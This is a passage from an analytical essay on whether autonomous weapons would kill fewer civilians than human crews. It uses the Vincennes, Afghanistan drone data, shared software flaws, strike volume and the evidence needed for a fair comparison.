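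According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe also told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the battle. In effect, Rogers needed proof that the airliner was harmless before he would hold fire. A programmer could instead make a weapon hold fire when the evidence is unclear, but a navy with hundreds of sailors aboard each ship would be reluctant to accept that setting.

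### Control before the last decision

Unlike Arkin, Lewis concluded from these failures that diplomats trusted the person who pulls the trigger too much and overlooked the many earlier points at which people could prevent a wrong strike. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, whom he cites, similarly treats the whole military targeting process as a means of human control.

After American forces killed at least 26 civilians at Bala Balouk in May 2009, the new commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how the international forces planned operations. Before an attack, they spent more time learning what normal life in the place looked like. They also placed snipers in advance, so that troops in trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties fell, and Lewis later analysed the available data and found no apparent harm to the missions. The UN mission in Afghanistan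 attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009. Other things in the war also changed, so the new rules can't account for the whole drop.

The Patriot battery that shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in 2003 had similar chances to avoid the mistake. An early-warning aircraft had tracked the fighters and reported them as friendly, but the battery did not connect that report with its own radar track. Planners had also not set up a safe corridor for returning aircraft.

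Lewis found that in the period he studied in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft. This was his most surprising finding, because many people expected drones to kill fewer civilians because they have sharp cameras and small warheads. He blamed poor information sharing and a complicated chain of command, and he warned that the result applied only to that time and place. The finding is still a good reason to distrust predictions about autonomous weapons that rest on their sensors and precision.

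He therefore wanted the Geneva talks to focus on preventing wrong strikes instead of on human control. The aim is sensible, but a state can count wrong strikes only after an attack, and only if somebody investigates them. It can check some forms of human control beforehand, such as whether somebody has set a time limit. Many of the safeguards he recommends are also forms of human control, exercised earlier.

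### No common error rate

Lewis's figure of one half is a share of casualties, not an error rate. It would be the same whether troops had misidentified their target in one strike in 20 or one in 500, so nobody can use it to calculate how accurate a machine would have to be to do better. No public field data give even a comparable figure for autonomous weapons. To provide one, an army would have to report how many strikes the weapons had made without human approval and what they had hit.

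Test results do not show whether less human control would protect civilians better. In the old Pentagon figures for Maven, human analysts identified objects correctly more often than the software did. Current software may well be better. The tests also did not measure how often the analysts or the software would have attacked a civilian.

Whether an autonomous weapon protects civilians better also depends on what it is compared with. An autonomous munition that attacks one vehicle may be much safer for a village than an artillery barrage, but more dangerous than a piloted drone whose crew has a clear picture and time to use it. The guiding principles on E-International Relations cover both situations: autonomy should either produce decisions of at least the same quality faster, or achieve a desired outcome when "other forms of control are denied". An army whose radio link is jammed can't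 use the piloted drone, but it can still decide not to attack.

### One flaw in every copy

If software misidentifies a certain tractor, every weapon with that software may make the same mistake until somebody corrects it, whereas when a tired soldier misidentifies a farmer, other soldiers usually don't make the same mistake that day.

Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes a year. With human crews, each strike has an independent 1% chance of hitting the wrong target. The army can expect 10 wrongful strikes a year, and in most years there will be between 4 and 16. Now suppose it uses autonomous weapons and installs a new software version each year. One version in ten has a hidden flaw that causes 10% of its strikes to hit the wrong target, and the rest make no mistakes. The average is still 10 wrongful strikes a year, but they all fall in the one year in ten when the software is flawed, which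 has about 100. A general who had seen five years without a wrongful strike would have little idea of the risk.

The advantage of a shared flaw is that a single correction can remove it from every weapon. If the army notices the flaw after 200 strikes and stops using the software, the bad year brings 20 wrongful strikes instead of 100, and the average falls to 2 a year. Autonomy would then be far safer than the crews in this example. But the army won't find the flaw if it records every tractor it hits as a destroyed tank.

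Human errors are not fully independent either, because crews share orders and expectations. If headquarters tells every crew to look for a white Corolla, several crews may follow the wrong one. Each crew still has a chance to notice something the others have missed.

### More accurate strikes, and more of them

A weapon can make fewer mistakes per strike and still kill more civilians if an army uses it more often. The total changes as follows:

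Change in wrongful strikes = change in error rate × change in number of strikes

If the machine is half as likely as a human crew to err on each strike but strikes three times as often, wrongful strikes rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The table uses invented figures and adds a case in which the army destroys the same number of military targets as before.

| | Human crews | Autonomous weapons, three times as many strikes | Autonomous weapons, same number of military targets destroyed |
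|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 300 | About 95 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful strikes | 10 | 15 | About 5 |
| Military targets destroyed | 90 | 285 | 90 |

A supporter of autonomy can point to the last column, which shows that the better weapon halves the number of wrongful strikes if an enemy has 90 tanks and the war ends when they are gone. Smaller warheads would help too. If they halved the number of civilians killed in each wrongful strike, even the 300 strikes would kill a quarter fewer in total.

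But armies do not always have a fixed list of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that people had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the army's software produced 100 in a day, and the army attacked half of them. These figures suggest that an army that can find more targets will attack more of them, but they do not show what autonomous weapons would do, because the software supports human decisions and the pace of the fighting had also changed. Weapons that need no crew may also make governments more willing to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. Arkin lists this objection and says he has answered it elsewhere.

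### Help for the person who decides

Much of the promised benefit is possible without removing human control. Three of the five proposals in the 2018 American paper, including software that searches video for civilians, need no autonomous weapon. After the *Vincennes* inquiry, Crowe recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This would have given the captain the software's advantage without giving the software control of the missiles. Arkin himself suggested systems that advise soldiers, and cruise missiles whose software determines when *not* to fire. A missile that could recognise a playground and turn away might have spared the school in Minab.

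Suppose human crews would aim 10% of their strikes at the wrong target, and software that can only block strikes catches half of those. About 5% of the remaining strikes would be aimed at the wrong target, as with the autonomous weapon in the table, but people would still choose every target. This would require the software to fail for different reasons than the crews, and the crews to stay as careful as they were without it. Automation bias makes the second condition doubtful.

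This arrangement doesn't work when a ship's crew is under missile attack and has no time for a second opinion, or when an operator has lost the link to the weapon and can't receive one. Neither problem arises with a munition that searches a road for an hour with a working link.

### What data would settle the dispute

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons regardless of the casualty figures. Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that there is something inherently morally wrong with using them. He concedes that the theoretical foundations of this view are weaker than critics of the weapons have sometimes claimed, but thinks they are strong enough to support a ban.

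For anyone who judges autonomous weapons by how many civilians they kill, the dispute is largely about facts. Lewis asked states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. He and Arkin both suggest that armies might have a duty to use autonomous weapons if those weapons proved safer. Lewis's reason is that the law requires feasible precautions. By the same reasoning, an army would have to keep a human check wherever it feasibly reduced harm to civilians.

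A useful comparison would need at least the following:

- what each strike actually hit, according to people who had visited the site or interviewed witnesses;
- how many civilians were in the area, so that a weapon used over empty ground did not look safer than a crew working in a town;
- the number of people each wrongful strike killed;
- the software version, so that a shared flaw would show up as a cluster;
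- how many strikes the army made before and after it acquired the weapons.

If a weapon cut the share of wrongful strikes from 10% to 5%, investigators would have to establish what was hit in about 430 strikes with the weapon and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of confirming the reduction at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares were 2% and 1%, they would need about 2,300 of each. These numbers assume independent errors, and a shared software flaw would raise them. The United States (2019) told the Group of Experts that the technology could make incidents easier to investigate, which is plausible if the weapon sends back its images and the army keeps them.

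Crash records let outsiders compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but armies publish nothing comparable about their strikes. Lewis cited a 2015 study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones, although other drivers were at fault. The American robotaxi company Waymo has since published studies, covering tens of millions of miles, in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars differ from those in the 2015 study, and the company did its own studies, but outsiders can check much of the evidence because companies report crashes to regulators, and police and insurers also keep records.

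Lewis proposed starting with easier settings, such as underwater operations and air defence, and learning from them before moving on to harder ones. That would limit the danger, but a good record at sea is little evidence of how a weapon would perform in a market town.

An army could also gather some of the evidence without letting a weapon choose any target. It could run the classifier in the background while human crews made every decision, and record what the software would have attacked. It would then investigate the cases where the two disagreed, and a sample of those where they agreed, because both may have mistaken the same tractor for a tank. Such a trial could show whether the software or the crew identifies targets better, but not whether the army would strike more often once it no longer needed the crews.
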